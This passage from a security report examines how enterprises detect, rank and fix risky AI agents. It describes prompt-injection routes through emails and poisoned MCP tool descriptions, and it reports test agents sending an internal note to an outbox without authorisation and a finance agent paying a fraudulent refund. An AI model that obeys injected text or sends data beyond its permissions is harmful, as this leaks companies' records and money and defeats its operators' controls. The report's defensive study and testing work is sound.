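A company that has recorded an agent's purpose precisely can also look for calls that the purpose doesn't require. For its weekly summary, the sales agent needs to request the open deals, read emails about stalled ones and post once to the chat. Any email it sends is outside that list, whether the cause is an attack, a misunderstanding or a badly written instruction. The same comparison would have flagged Goel's test agent when it used a shell its task didn't need.

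*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) uses a strict form of this comparison. Each test task has an authorised plan listing the permitted calls and their inputs, and software compares this plan with the calls the agent carried out. In three cases, an agent read an internal note as planned, then sent it to an outbox without authorisation. The software confirmed that the sent text was identical to the note.

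Such exact plans suit agents with a fixed routine. A general assistant may need different tools for every request, and a list long enough to cover them all would flag almost nothing. The comparison also misses attacks that stay within the plan. The finance agent that paid the fraudulent refund used only the tools it needed, and a harmful summary goes out through the same chat tool as a good one. To catch these attacks, the company has to check the data as well as the tool, as AgentRaft does before release.

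Over a few months, the comparison also produces a list of permissions that the agent has never used. Some of these may still be needed, since an agent may use some tools only at the end of the year. The agent's owner should be able to identify those tools.

### Wrong labels and changed tools

Wrong labels cause errors in every detection method that relies on them. For example, a rule that uses the label "public sink" to find leaks will miss a leak through a tool that should have the label but doesn't, and will report a false leak through a harmless tool that has it.

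Some tools are easier to label than others. Reviewers in the MCP-SEC study needed about 10 seconds to label a tool that reads a file, but 50 to 60 seconds for one that searches many sources at once, because they had to work out what it could reach. Other labels depend on facts that tool descriptions don't contain. For example, Jira is an untrusted source if the support inbox feeds into it, and the sales channel becomes a public sink when someone invites a customer, even though the agent has not changed.

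Tools can also change after a company has approved them. The operator of an MCP server might offer a harmless tool, wait until people have installed it, and then add instructions for the agent to its description. Invariant Labs' scanner raises warning W003 when a tool's description has changed, but this doesn't help if the operator changes only the code. A separate warning covers skills that fetch instructions from the internet at run time, because whoever controls the web address can change the agent's behaviour without editing the skill.

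Labels therefore need an expiry date. It makes sense to rescan whenever a tool's description, an agent's connections or the membership of a shared channel changes, and also at regular intervals to catch changes that nobody noticed.

### Possible paths that no agent takes

Configuration analysis reports every path available to an agent, though the agent may never take most of them. Snyk's *gh-code-scanning* (2026), an automated audit of a skill that turns code-scanning alerts into tasks for developers, rated the skill medium risk because the alerts can contain text written by outsiders, which influences what the agent does next. The warning is accurate, but the skill is designed to read alerts. Outside text is only one condition for an attack, and whether an attack is possible depends on the agent's other tools.

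A path can be a risk even if the logs show no sign of its use. The sales agent may have worked for a year without sending anything to a stranger, but the first malicious email could make it do so. However, a team that receives a warning about every agent that reads outside text will soon stop reading the warnings. Requiring a complete chain before raising an alarm reduces the number of warnings, but it can miss a chain in which one tool has the wrong label.

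### When the test itself is wrong

Published accuracy figures depend on test cases being correctly labeled as attacks or non-attacks. Ahmed and Abbas found that they had mislabeled cases in their own earlier experiment. They had given four small open models a set of tools, some with normal descriptions and some with "poisoned" descriptions telling the agent to forward whatever it read. At first, attacks appeared to succeed only where the descriptions were poisoned.

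However, one of the grading software's conditions for recording an attack was the poisoned description itself. If an agent used two tools exactly as the user had asked, the software recorded a harmless success when the descriptions were normal and a successful attack when they were poisoned. Ahmed and Abbas regraded the results by behaviour alone. Of the 70 cases recorded as successful attacks or attempted hijacks, 58 were ordinary tasks the agent had completed as authorised. In the whole experiment, only the three leaks of the internal note and one other unauthorised message remained, all from the same model.

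The experiment was also much smaller than it looked. Its 10,200 runs used only 180 different requests, built from 15 tasks, and the models ran with randomness switched off, so repeating a request gave the same answer every time. In 84 of the 180, the agent's output didn't meet the format the software required, so those cases don't show whether the model resisted the attack or gave in. Some of the planned attack texts never reached the models.

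The software had passed its tests before the experiment because one of them contained the same wrong assumption. Ahmed and Abbas propose a simple check that would have exposed this assumption. The tester keeps the recorded behaviour the same and changes only the label for whether the case was meant to be an attack. If the grade changes, it isn't a measure of behaviour.

A detector tuned on the original grades would have flagged ordinary work and scored well for it. A company can avoid this problem when testing a scanner by setting up copies of its own agents, some with a complete chain of tools and others with a similar but harmless chain. Whoever judges the alarms shouldn't know which copies are which.

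## How do enterprises decide which agents to fix first?

A scan of a large company can flag dozens of agents, and the security team has to decide which to fix first. Teams usually fix software flaws in order of severity score. Using that method for agents can put the wrong ones first, because an agent's danger usually comes from a combination of properties, most of which aren't flaws.

### Why scores for software flaws rank agents poorly

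The standard scoring system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly this would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the systems involved. Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are critical, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium.

*Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, describes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a measure of severity but "not a measure of risk". Suppose a flaw in an agent program lets text in an email determine the agent's next tool call. The published base score is the same for every company that runs the program, whether its agent can read customer records or only product manuals. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*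 therefore recommends adding two groups of metrics to the base score, one for the current threat and one for the company's own environment.

These additions make CVSS more useful, but it still needs a flaw to score. The sales agent may have none, since its risks come from permissions that somebody chose to grant. *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026), by the head of threat research at the security vendor Spektion, makes a similar point about methods based on CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

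CVSS also scores one finding at a time. A team that scores the sales agent's inbox access, its credentials and its outgoing email separately might rate each one medium and move on to something that looks worse.

### Obsidian's combination table

Aman A.'s May 2026 article for Obsidian Security addresses this with a table of seven combinations of three factors each. The table gives a severity rating for each factor and for the combination as a whole. All seven combinations are rated critical, even though three of them contain only factors rated medium. The other four each have at least one factor rated high.

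One familiar combination of medium findings is company-wide access, the credentials of an administrator who created the agent, and sensitive data. Aman A. advises teams to sort agents by their combined rating, so an agent with three medium findings may come before one with a single high finding.

According to the article, agent risks multiply, so two medium findings together become critical, whereas ordinary scoring adds risks and would rate the pair slightly worse than medium.

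Severity labels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Somebody has to turn them into numbers before multiplying, and the result depends on the numbers they choose. If low, medium, high and critical are 1, 2, 3 and 4, two medium findings give 2 × 2 = 4, which is critical. If the same labels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, two medium findings give 1 × 1 = 1, which is medium.

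Incident data could show how much a combination adds to risk if researchers compared how often agents with both properties, only one, or neither cause an incident. Aman A. doesn't make this comparison. The article's main evidence is the Salesloft Drift theft, in which Aman A. argues that each weakness would have rated medium on its own. But one incident chosen afterwards can't show how many companies had the same combination and weren't harmed. Aman A. is the SEO manager at Obsidian, which sells software that detects these combinations.

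One entry in the table also lists creator credentials and the lack of a check on the user's permissions as separate factors. This counts the same fact twice, because an agent that runs on its creator's credentials normally skips that check.

The idea behind the table is still sound. Company-wide access and creator credentials are far more dangerous together than apart, so it makes sense to check for them together. That doesn't justify a particular score, though, and it doesn't apply to every pair of findings. For example, an old password and a vague description of the agent's purpose are both worth fixing, but neither makes the other much worse.

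### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) keeps CVSS and adds the properties of the agent. The current version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). In that version, OWASP sets out four steps:

1. Give the vulnerability a CVSS 4.0 base score.
2. Rate the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, and add up the ratings.
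3. Choose a threat multiplier. It is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit exists (the default), and 0.5 if the vulnerability is only theoretical.
4. Choose a mitigation factor. It is 1 for weak or no protection (the default), 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

The formula is then:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

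AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift is a share of the distance between the CVSS score and 10, so the result cannot exceed 10. The third column of the following table gives OWASP's ratings for one of its examples, in which an attacker gradually changes the goals of a long-running online assistant. The last column applies OWASP's definitions to the sales agent.

| Factor | What earns a full point | OWASP's assistant | Sales agent |
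|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without a person's consent | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts drive the tool calls | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak limits | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
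| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Switches roles while running | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or code | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **6.5** | **5.5** |

The assistant gives inaccurate answers but doesn't crash or leak a whole database, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the AIVSS score is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the finding from low to high severity. OWASP advises companies in this position to restrict the agent, because fixing the small technical weakness would barely lower the risk.

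The sales agent's zero for identity shows a gap in OWASP's factors. An agent gets a full point if it can take on different roles and zero if its identity is fixed. The sales agent always uses its builder's administrator account, so it scores zero even though that access is one of its most dangerous properties. A careful assessor can account for those rights in the tools rating or the CVSS score, but the identity factor won't prompt them to.

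It is also unclear where to count human approval. Suppose assessors give an attack on the sales agent through inbound email a CVSS score of 7.0, which makes the AIVSS score 8.6. If a person then starts approving everything the agent sends, the company could lower the autonomy rating to 0, treat the approval as partial mitigation, or do both.

| How the company counts the approval | AIVSS score | Band |
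|---|---|---|
| No approval in place | 8.6 | High |
| Lower autonomy rating | 8.3 | High |
| Partial mitigation | 7.1 | High |
| Both | 6.9 | Medium |

The same change can therefore leave the agent in the high band or move it down to medium. The mitigation factor has even more influence at its lowest value, 0.67, which applies when protection is strong. This value caps every score at 6.7, so no finding with strong protection can be rated high or critical, however bad the vulnerability. OWASP calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it once companies report how well mitigations work.

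OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal too. It tells companies not to average them, and to treat findings in the same band as equally urgent. This can leave a company with little basis for ranking its findings. The CVSS scores for OWASP's own ten examples cover all four bands, from 2.1 to 9.4, but with no mitigation, seven of their AIVSS scores are critical and the other three are high, so seven findings would tie for first priority.

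AIVSS scores each vulnerability separately, so an agent with five vulnerabilities has five scores. OWASP recommends that a committee use these scores and its own judgement to give the agent an overall classification of high, moderate or low.

### How much the order depends on the formula

The AIVSS formula has changed considerably since version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the two multipliers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment standard for agents, uses that version. With the same inputs, OWASP's online assistant would score 4.2 under the old formula and 7.1 under the new one. Averaging could also give a severe flaw a score below its CVSS score if the agent had few risky properties, which the uplift in the new formula never does.

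Simple addition has a different problem, which *Recursive Governance* (2026) demonstrates with an agent inventory. The paper weights each tool by what it can do:

| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads from an outside service | 1.0 |
| Makes changes that someone can reverse | 2.5 |
| Makes changes that nobody can reverse, such as a wire transfer | 5.0 |

These weights look reasonable for single tools, but adding them up would give 20 points to an agent with 40 tools for reading internal data and only 5 to an agent with one tool for wire transfers. The paper therefore limits how much the number of tools can add to an agent's score, and considers the breadth of an agent's tools separately from their severity.

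Weights are also hard to justify. The Skill Agentic Risk Score rates skills, which are packaged instructions, from 0 to 3 on five properties. Data sensitivity and irreversibility have a weight of 1.5, while the other three (how easily someone can steer the skill off its task, how far harm spreads, and how much the skill adds to a chain) have a weight of 2. *SkillVetBench* (2026) gives the first two a lower weight because they overlap with CVSS. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same weights but justifies them on the grounds that neither property is a way to attack. A skill rated 3 on data sensitivity and irreversibility and 0 on the rest would score 3.3 out of 10, which the second paper would label "benign".

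*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) compared two risk formulas by applying both to the same 13 open-source agents. The first scored each agent on autonomy, its most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance, and the second was based on penalties. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. The formulas broadly agreed, but the figure is imprecise with only 13 agents, and both formulas could still be wrong. The first formula put one agent in its high band, none in its critical or low bands, and the other twelve in the middle. Dutta and Moharir intend the score for sorting agents and finding out what drives their risk, and don't expect it to replace expert review.

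### When nearly every agent matches

A combination rule is of limited use for ranking agents if most of them match it. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (2026), Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov assessed 100 agent products in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and workplace assistants. They found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the products, including every product in eight of the ten classes.

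Suppose a company runs 100 agents, 98 of which match the trifecta, and five of the 98 will leak data in the next year. An agent picked at random has a 5% chance of being one of the five, and a matching agent has a 5.1% chance. All five match the rule, but it hardly helps the company choose where to start. If a narrower rule matched ten agents and four of them went on to leak data, a matching agent would have a 40% chance of being a leaking one. The company would start with those ten but would have to find the fifth leaking agent some other way.

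The 98% figure describes products in their documented default configuration, not the agents companies run, so a company that has removed outgoing email from its agents may get a much lower figure. The assessment's main text also counts the ability to execute tools as the third part of the trifecta, whereas Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which sets out the method, requires a default channel for sending data outside. An agent that runs code on an isolated machine would meet only the first definition.

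All three lead authors work for Adversa AI, which sells AI security products. Adversa AI overstates the finding in its launch notice for the assessment, claiming that 98% of agents "ship critically vulnerable out of the box". An agent with the trifecta gives attackers what they need to steal data, but the attack still has to get past the model and any other defences.

The trifecta is still useful for setting a minimum score. Adversa AI gives every product that has it at least 4.8 out of 10 for attack surface, then uses other properties to distinguish between them. If nearly all of a company's agents have the trifecta, changing a setting they share may work better than fixing them one by one.

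### What separates agents that match the same rule

Four questions do most of the work.

Which agent to fix first depends partly on who can reach it. A sales agent that any stranger can email has far more possible attackers than an agent that reads only a file maintained by two accountants. It also matters who can ask the agent questions, especially if it runs on credentials other than their own.

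**How sensitive are the data and systems the agent can reach?** A list of meeting rooms and a payroll database both count as private data under the trifecta, but the payroll database is much more sensitive. The company's existing data classification can help the team judge sensitivity, provided that the team checks what the agent's credentials can open and not just the data listed in its description.

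**Can someone undo the agent's actions?** Neelou and colleagues compare agents by how long people have to intervene. A voice agent may issue a refund within milliseconds, while a coding agent's mistake often stays reversible for minutes or hours.

**Would anyone notice in time?** Neelou and colleagues found that 38% of the products complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly raise an alarm. They also found that 37% do well on logging but poorly on the controls that prevent or limit harm, so a good audit trail isn't much evidence that an agent is safe.

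Neelou and colleagues suggest a faster first sort, asking whether the agent executes tools and whether it does so in a sandbox. They report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. Part of this comes from overlap in the scoring, because their tool execution rating covers running code, file access and exposure of credentials, and their blast radius score counts all three again. The two questions also work better for comparing products than for comparing a company's business agents, since a sales agent can leak the customer database without executing code.

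The assessment's final score is a poor guide to what to fix. It measures a product's capability relative to its defences, so a higher score is better, and a larger blast radius raises it. If two products both have an attack surface of 5 and a defence score of 7, the formula makes each product's final score equal to its blast radius. A product that could do great damage (8 out of 10) then scores 8, which Adversa AI's guide labels "minimal risk", while one that could do little damage (2 out of 10) scores 2, labelled "critical risk". That may suit a buyer who wants a powerful, well-defended product, but a security team deciding what to fix should look at the attack surface, blast radius and defence scores separately.

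### Ranking three agents in three ways

Suppose a company has flagged the sales agent, a payments agent and a manuals agent. The payments agent pays approved supplier invoices every night, using only the company's accounting system. The manuals agent answers employees' questions from published product manuals.

| | Sales agent | Payments agent | Manuals agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put text in front of it | Anyone with the email address | Finance staff | All employees |
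| What is at stake | Customer records | Company money | Published manuals |
| Can someone undo the harm? | No, once data has leaked | Rarely, once money has gone | Yes |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably not | At the end of the month | Users would, from bad answers |

The company's scanner reports these findings:

- The sales agent has four medium findings: administrator credentials, untrusted email, unapproved outgoing messages, and more data than its purpose requires.
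- The payments agent has one high finding, because it pays without approval, and one medium finding, because nobody reviews the payments until the end of the month.
- The manuals agent has six medium findings: no owner, a key in its configuration, no replacement of that key, company-wide access, missing logs and a vague purpose.

The first method counts a medium finding as 2 points and a high finding as 3, then adds up the points. The second rates an agent critical if it has the lethal trifecta and nobody approves its messages. Otherwise, the agent gets the rating of its worst finding. The third multiplies the estimated chance of a serious incident in the next year by the estimated loss.

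| Agent | Sum of severities | Combination rule | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | 8 (second) | Critical (first) | 5% × $400,000 = $20,000 (second) |
| Payments agent | 5 (third) | High (second) | 2% × $3,000,000 = $60,000 (first) |
| Manuals agent | 12 (first) | Medium (third) | 20% × $2,000 = $400 (third) |

Each method puts a different agent first. The sum ranks the manuals agent highest because it has the most findings, although there is almost nothing to steal or break. Its score would rise further if the scanner split one finding into two. The top agent under the combination rule is the sales agent, which an outsider can attack from start to finish. But the rule doesn't account for how much money the payments agent handles. It also covers only theft, so it misses an agent that misreads an invoice and pays ten times too much.

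The third method comes closest to what the company cares about, but it depends on invented numbers. If the chance of a leak from the sales agent were 15% instead of 5%, its expected loss would also be $60,000. No company has enough incidents to distinguish a 5% chance from a 15% chance for a single agent, so the order of the top two is a guess.

The manuals agent's rank is much more certain, because its expected loss would have to be 50 times larger to match the sales agent's. Rough estimates can therefore show which agents can wait, even when they are too imprecise to rank the most urgent ones. Among those, the company might start with whichever agent it can fix faster.

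The average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A small company might survive a $400,000 loss but not the $3 million loss the payments agent could cause, so it would have a reason to fix that agent first even if the expected losses were equal.

A decision tree avoids this arithmetic by leading from a few questions directly to an action. OWASP is drafting one for agents, based on an existing method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, and intends companies to use it alongside AIVSS. Using the four questions above, a company might suspend any agent that could do serious, irreversible harm without anyone noticing in time. Under that rule, it would suspend the sales and payments agents today and leave the manuals agent until its next review. Someone still has to decide what counts as serious and whether the business can do without the agent in the meantime.

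### How companies triage in practice

There is more published advice on which agents to fix first than evidence of how companies decide. Aman A. writes that most teams have a list of individual findings but no way to score combinations of them. This is plausible, but Aman A. gives no data to support it.

Illumio's survey gives some indirect evidence, since the answers Zorz reports are about controls for AI rather than the order in which companies fix agents. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent is permitted to do, which put it last. Constraints built into the AI, external containment and human oversight all ranked near the top. A company that hasn't defined what its agents may do will have trouble telling which ones are doing more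 than they should.

Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says companies put off restricting useful agents because nobody wants to disrupt them. They plan to do it once they understand the agents better, "but that day rarely comes". If he is right, ranking agents won't get much fixed by itself, because the ones at the top are often the ones people rely on most.

Published advice differs on where to begin. Aman A. would start with agents that the public or the whole company can use, and among those, fix the ones with creator credentials first. Neelou and colleagues would start with products that combine a large attack surface with weak defences. Of the three agents above, Aman A. would begin with the manuals agent, the only one open to all employees, although the team would probably move on after a quick look at its data. If the builder had shared the sales agent with everyone, that agent would come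 first. Neither approach would necessarily pick out the payments agent, which few people can reach.

Aman A. also suggests telling managers what a finding could lead to instead of giving them a score. For the sales agent, the team might say that anyone with the sales address could get the agent to email out customer records without anybody seeing it happen. A sales director can weigh that against the value of the weekly summary, which is hard to do with a score of 8.6.

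### Who owns the decision?

A security analyst can estimate how easily someone could attack a sales team's AI agent, but may not know how losing the agent would affect the team. The sales director knows this but has a reason to play down the risk.

Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved an agent responsible for the outcome, and never the vendor, because regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deployed an agent responsible for what it does. Neelou and colleagues also want a named owner for each agent, but they would choose the team that can revoke its access over the team that selected it.

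These proposals cover different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. During an attack, nobody has time to consult the sales director, so whoever can revoke access is best placed to stop the agent. Whether to accept a known risk for another three months is a business decision, and the person who benefits from the agent should have to justify that decision.

OWASP proposes a more formal arrangement with two groups. A senior governance board, which includes the head of security, the general counsel and a privacy officer, decides which kinds of agents the company allows and what controls they need. A separate committee of security, privacy and engineering specialists classifies each agent before release and after major changes, and refers the riskiest ones to the board.

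A large bank may need both groups, but a company with 200 agents and a small security team would soon have a long queue. Software could apply the combination rules and the four questions first, so that people discuss only the agents near the top. The company would also need a rule for agents whose owner doesn't respond. Nandakumara's rule is that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production. That would take the manuals agent offline first, even though it is the least dangerous of the three.

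## Which changes break a risky combination, and what do they cost?

Switching an agent off removes its risk along with everything useful it does. A company can often keep most of the usefulness by instead removing one condition of the dangerous combination. It is usually best to remove the condition the agent's work depends on least.

### Removing one part of the trifecta

Outsiders can't steer the model if none of their text reaches it. The sales agent could be limited to reading mail from colleagues, but it would then miss customers' messages about stalled deals, which often explain the delay. It could still make mistakes, and a colleague might forward a malicious message.

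Filtering out only the malicious text would let the agent do more of its work, but it's much less reliable. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar cites a test of 12 such defences in which human attackers got past every one. The article advises companies to assume that attackers will sometimes control the model, and to limit the damage with controls outside it.

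Withholding sensitive data leaves an attacker with little to steal. A company can remove a tool or narrow its permissions, but some agents have to handle confidential documents. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps the document away from the model. When an agent opens an invoice, a gateway stores the original and gives the model a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. The model can use the number to request that the invoice be sent to an approver. A separate program attaches the invoice only if the company's policy allows that exact request, and it rejects the request if the recipient has changed since the request was approved.

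In 496 attack scenarios, unprotected agents leaked data in 94% of cases and agents using SecureClaw in 3%. On a different set of tasks without attacks, SecureClaw lowered the success rate from 70.1% to 60.8%. The tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The summaries SecureClaw gives agents can still leak what they contain, and an agent that sees only a summary can't spot an unusual clause in a contract.

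Letting an agent send data only to approved recipients blocks data theft even after a prompt injection has succeeded. Developers often have to add this check themselves. According to an audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), common agent frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call by default, so an agent with an email tool may be able to email anyone.

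For the most sensitive systems, McKerchar recommends "sealed" tools. The agent chooses an action and fills in a few fields, while a separate program holds the credential and composes the network request. Cursor couldn't have written stolen credentials into a web address through such a tool. But someone has to define every connection in advance, and a research agent can't work from a short list of websites. Restricting recipients also doesn't prevent harmful changes inside the company, such as deleting a record.

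### Replacing the creator's credentials

Running an agent on each user's own credentials prevents users from using its builder's access through the agent. But the agent then can't answer questions for colleagues who lack access to the underlying system, and builders sometimes share an agent to help those colleagues.

An agent using the right person's credentials may still have more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would prevent the theft of private code, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which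 requires write access.

Narrow credentials therefore require some work every time the task changes. McKerchar describes a login standard that reduces this work. The user approves a request on their own device, and the program acting for the agent receives a short-lived token for that one transaction. This doesn't help with the sales agent's Monday run, because no user is present to approve the request.

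### When splitting an agent only moves the problem

Splitting an agent in two can preserve all its functions while keeping the dangerous ones apart, but the split has to separate the data as well as the tools. An agent that gives up a permission still keeps whatever it has read. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore count every property the agent has held since its session began, and have sub-agents inherit those properties. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) similarly sets one limit on authority for a whole task, and all sub-agents derive their authority from that limit.

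These rules work within one task, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't track data passed to an unrelated agent, which is how the refund fraud worked. Splitting capabilities between agents still leaves the group with the risky combination if one agent can pass free text or documents to another that has the capability it lacks.

Limiting the handoff to a deal number and a date avoids this, but the receiving agent then can't explain why a customer is unhappy.

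### Approval and retirement

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps requests rare. This matters because people approve most requests; Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure of 93% for its coding agent. Even with approval, the agent can still read more data than it needs, and its work stops if it needs approval when nobody is available to answer.

Some of these decisions can wait until there is more evidence. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web guide that tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the developer saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. Kairos installs the script in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. If the script tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the request and discards the script.

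In tests, agents completed 82.7% of harmless tasks without protection, but only 42.7% when Kairos refused every action that its written policy didn't clear. When Kairos held the doubtful actions and decided later, agents completed 85.1%, and attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases instead of 47.0%. Kairos can't hold a request if the agent needs the answer to continue. By default, a language model makes the later decisions, so an attacker might fool the model.

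Retiring an unowned agent removes its risk but may disrupt work that nobody knew depended on it. A company could revoke the agent's credentials for a month before deleting it and see whether anyone complains. An agent that runs once a quarter would need a longer trial.

### The cheapest sufficient set for the sales agent

The sales agent needs only a few of these remedies:

1. Remove the tool that sends email, which the weekly summary doesn't use.
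2. Replace the builder's administrator credentials with an account that can read only the 40 open deals and the sales inbox. This also removes the shared drive and the other customer records.
3. Fix the chat tool to one channel that only employees can read, with automatic loading of links and images turned off.
4. Name an owner who checks the summary and the agent's access once a month.

The first three changes remove the attacker's way of sending data out and put most of the data out of reach. They take an administrator some time to make, and the agent can no longer answer questions about old customers. The company doesn't need to block customers' emails, split the agent or have someone approve every post.

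A stranger could still put false information in the summary. If a finance agent acts on the summary, the company should require approval for payments to a new account, because the payment is the step that is hard to undo.

### Noyan's three-source design

These fixes suit an agent with one fixed task. An agent that takes different requests all day needs different permissions for each, yet companies usually give it everything its role might ever require. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, calls the gap between those permissions and the current task's needs a context-privilege mismatch. The paper proposes to close it with three controls:

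- A role ceiling lists the most that an agent in each department may hold. In Noyan's fictional company, a legal agent can never query the database directly.
- A task classifier, which is a separate language model, reads the user's request and predicts which permissions it needs. The agent has no say, since a compromised agent could invent reasons for more access. The classifier must be more confident to grant a risky permission, such as sending external email, than a mild one, such as reading the internal wiki.
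- A combination ban removes sets of permissions that are dangerous together. An agent that can read the company's database can't also send external email or make web requests.

The agent receives a permission only if the ceiling allows it, the classifier predicts it and the ban doesn't remove it. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to compare last quarter's customer losses, which are in the database, with an industry figure on a public website.

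| Permission | Within the role ceiling? | Predicted for this task? | Removed by the ban? | Granted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Make web requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read email | Yes | No | – | No |

The agent can find the company's own figure but not the industry's, so the analyst would have to look up the industry figure separately. This could happen often, because Noyan put web requests in the analysts' ceiling so that they could add outside data to reports. Noyan also notes that companies often combine database queries with requests to internal web addresses. A ban on the whole tool would block those requests too.

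An attacker who manipulates the classifier can gain only access that is within the ceiling and permitted by the ban. The classifier's other weakness is that it uses only the opening request. An engineer's agent may start by reading a ticket and later need the source code, so the company must either grant too much access at the start or interrupt the work. If an agent keeps its context between tasks, the ban must also count permissions from earlier tasks, for the reason Parkinson and colleagues give.

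### What Noyan measured

The paper does not test whether the design protects anything, because Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or run attacks against the system. Noyan provides a dataset for that work, with 600 invented requests from six departments, each labelled with the smallest set of permissions it needs from a list of 15. One language model call generated the requests without the permission list, and another assigned the labels.

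To check the labels, one reviewer relabelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. The reviewer's labels and the model's had a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. It rose to 0.967 after the same reviewer reconsidered the disagreements and attributed half of them to human error. The labels seem fairly consistent, but a second reviewer might have labelled some requests differently.

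Noyan also reports that policy violations, meaning plausible requests that needed a permission outside their department's ceiling, fell from 46 to 3. Noyan resolved them by widening the ceilings in three ways and clarifying the policy in two, then generated the requests again. The drop therefore shows that the rules now fit the work better, partly because they allow more. For example, agents in three more departments may now read email, which exposes them to text from strangers.

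A company could run the design in its observe-only mode before enforcing its restrictions. The agent keeps all the access its role ceiling allows, and the software records each call that the full system would have denied. This gives no protection beyond the ceiling, but the record shows which legitimate tasks the restrictions would break. McKerchar likewise suggests starting with logging alone. The company should set a date for switching to enforcement, because otherwise the trial may continue indefinitely.

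### How much work do narrower permissions prevent?

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can use and what inputs it can give them. For instance, an agent may be allowed to send chat messages only to Alice. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Conventional software then checks whether each change would permit anything new and, if so, requires approval. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

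Progent cut the attack success rate on a standard benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks, even though the researchers approved every change automatically. Removing the tools a task didn't seem to need stopped fewer attacks and lost more useful work.

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) determines which tools a type of task needs by removing tools in a test environment, running the task again and checking whether it still succeeds. One agent had 47 tools and had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no noticeable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs. A company that keeps every tool its agents use will therefore keep some they don't need.

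The following table compares task success with and without restrictions. The tests used different tasks and models, so only the two figures in each row can be compared.

| Restriction | Tested by | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Luo and colleagues | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | Luo and colleagues | 79.4% | 77.1% |
| Progent, with handwritten rules | Luo and colleagues | 79.4% | 76.3% |
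| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Kairos, refusing doubtful actions | Hempel and colleagues | 82.7% | 42.7% |
| Kairos, deciding later | Hempel and colleagues | 82.7% | 85.1% |

PRISM removed 78% of the agent's tools, and task success fell by about one percentage point, a difference that could be chance. With the remaining tools, the agent took a high-risk action in 6.1% of injection tests, compared with 58.2% when it had every tool. But each team tested its own system, and the simulated tasks were narrower than real work.

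CaMeL fixes an agent's plan in advance, and how much useful work the agent can still do depends heavily on its tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL retained only 31.0% of useful work across seven agents. It retained none for the three that handled coding projects, shopping and daily errands, because it couldn't turn those tasks into a complete plan.

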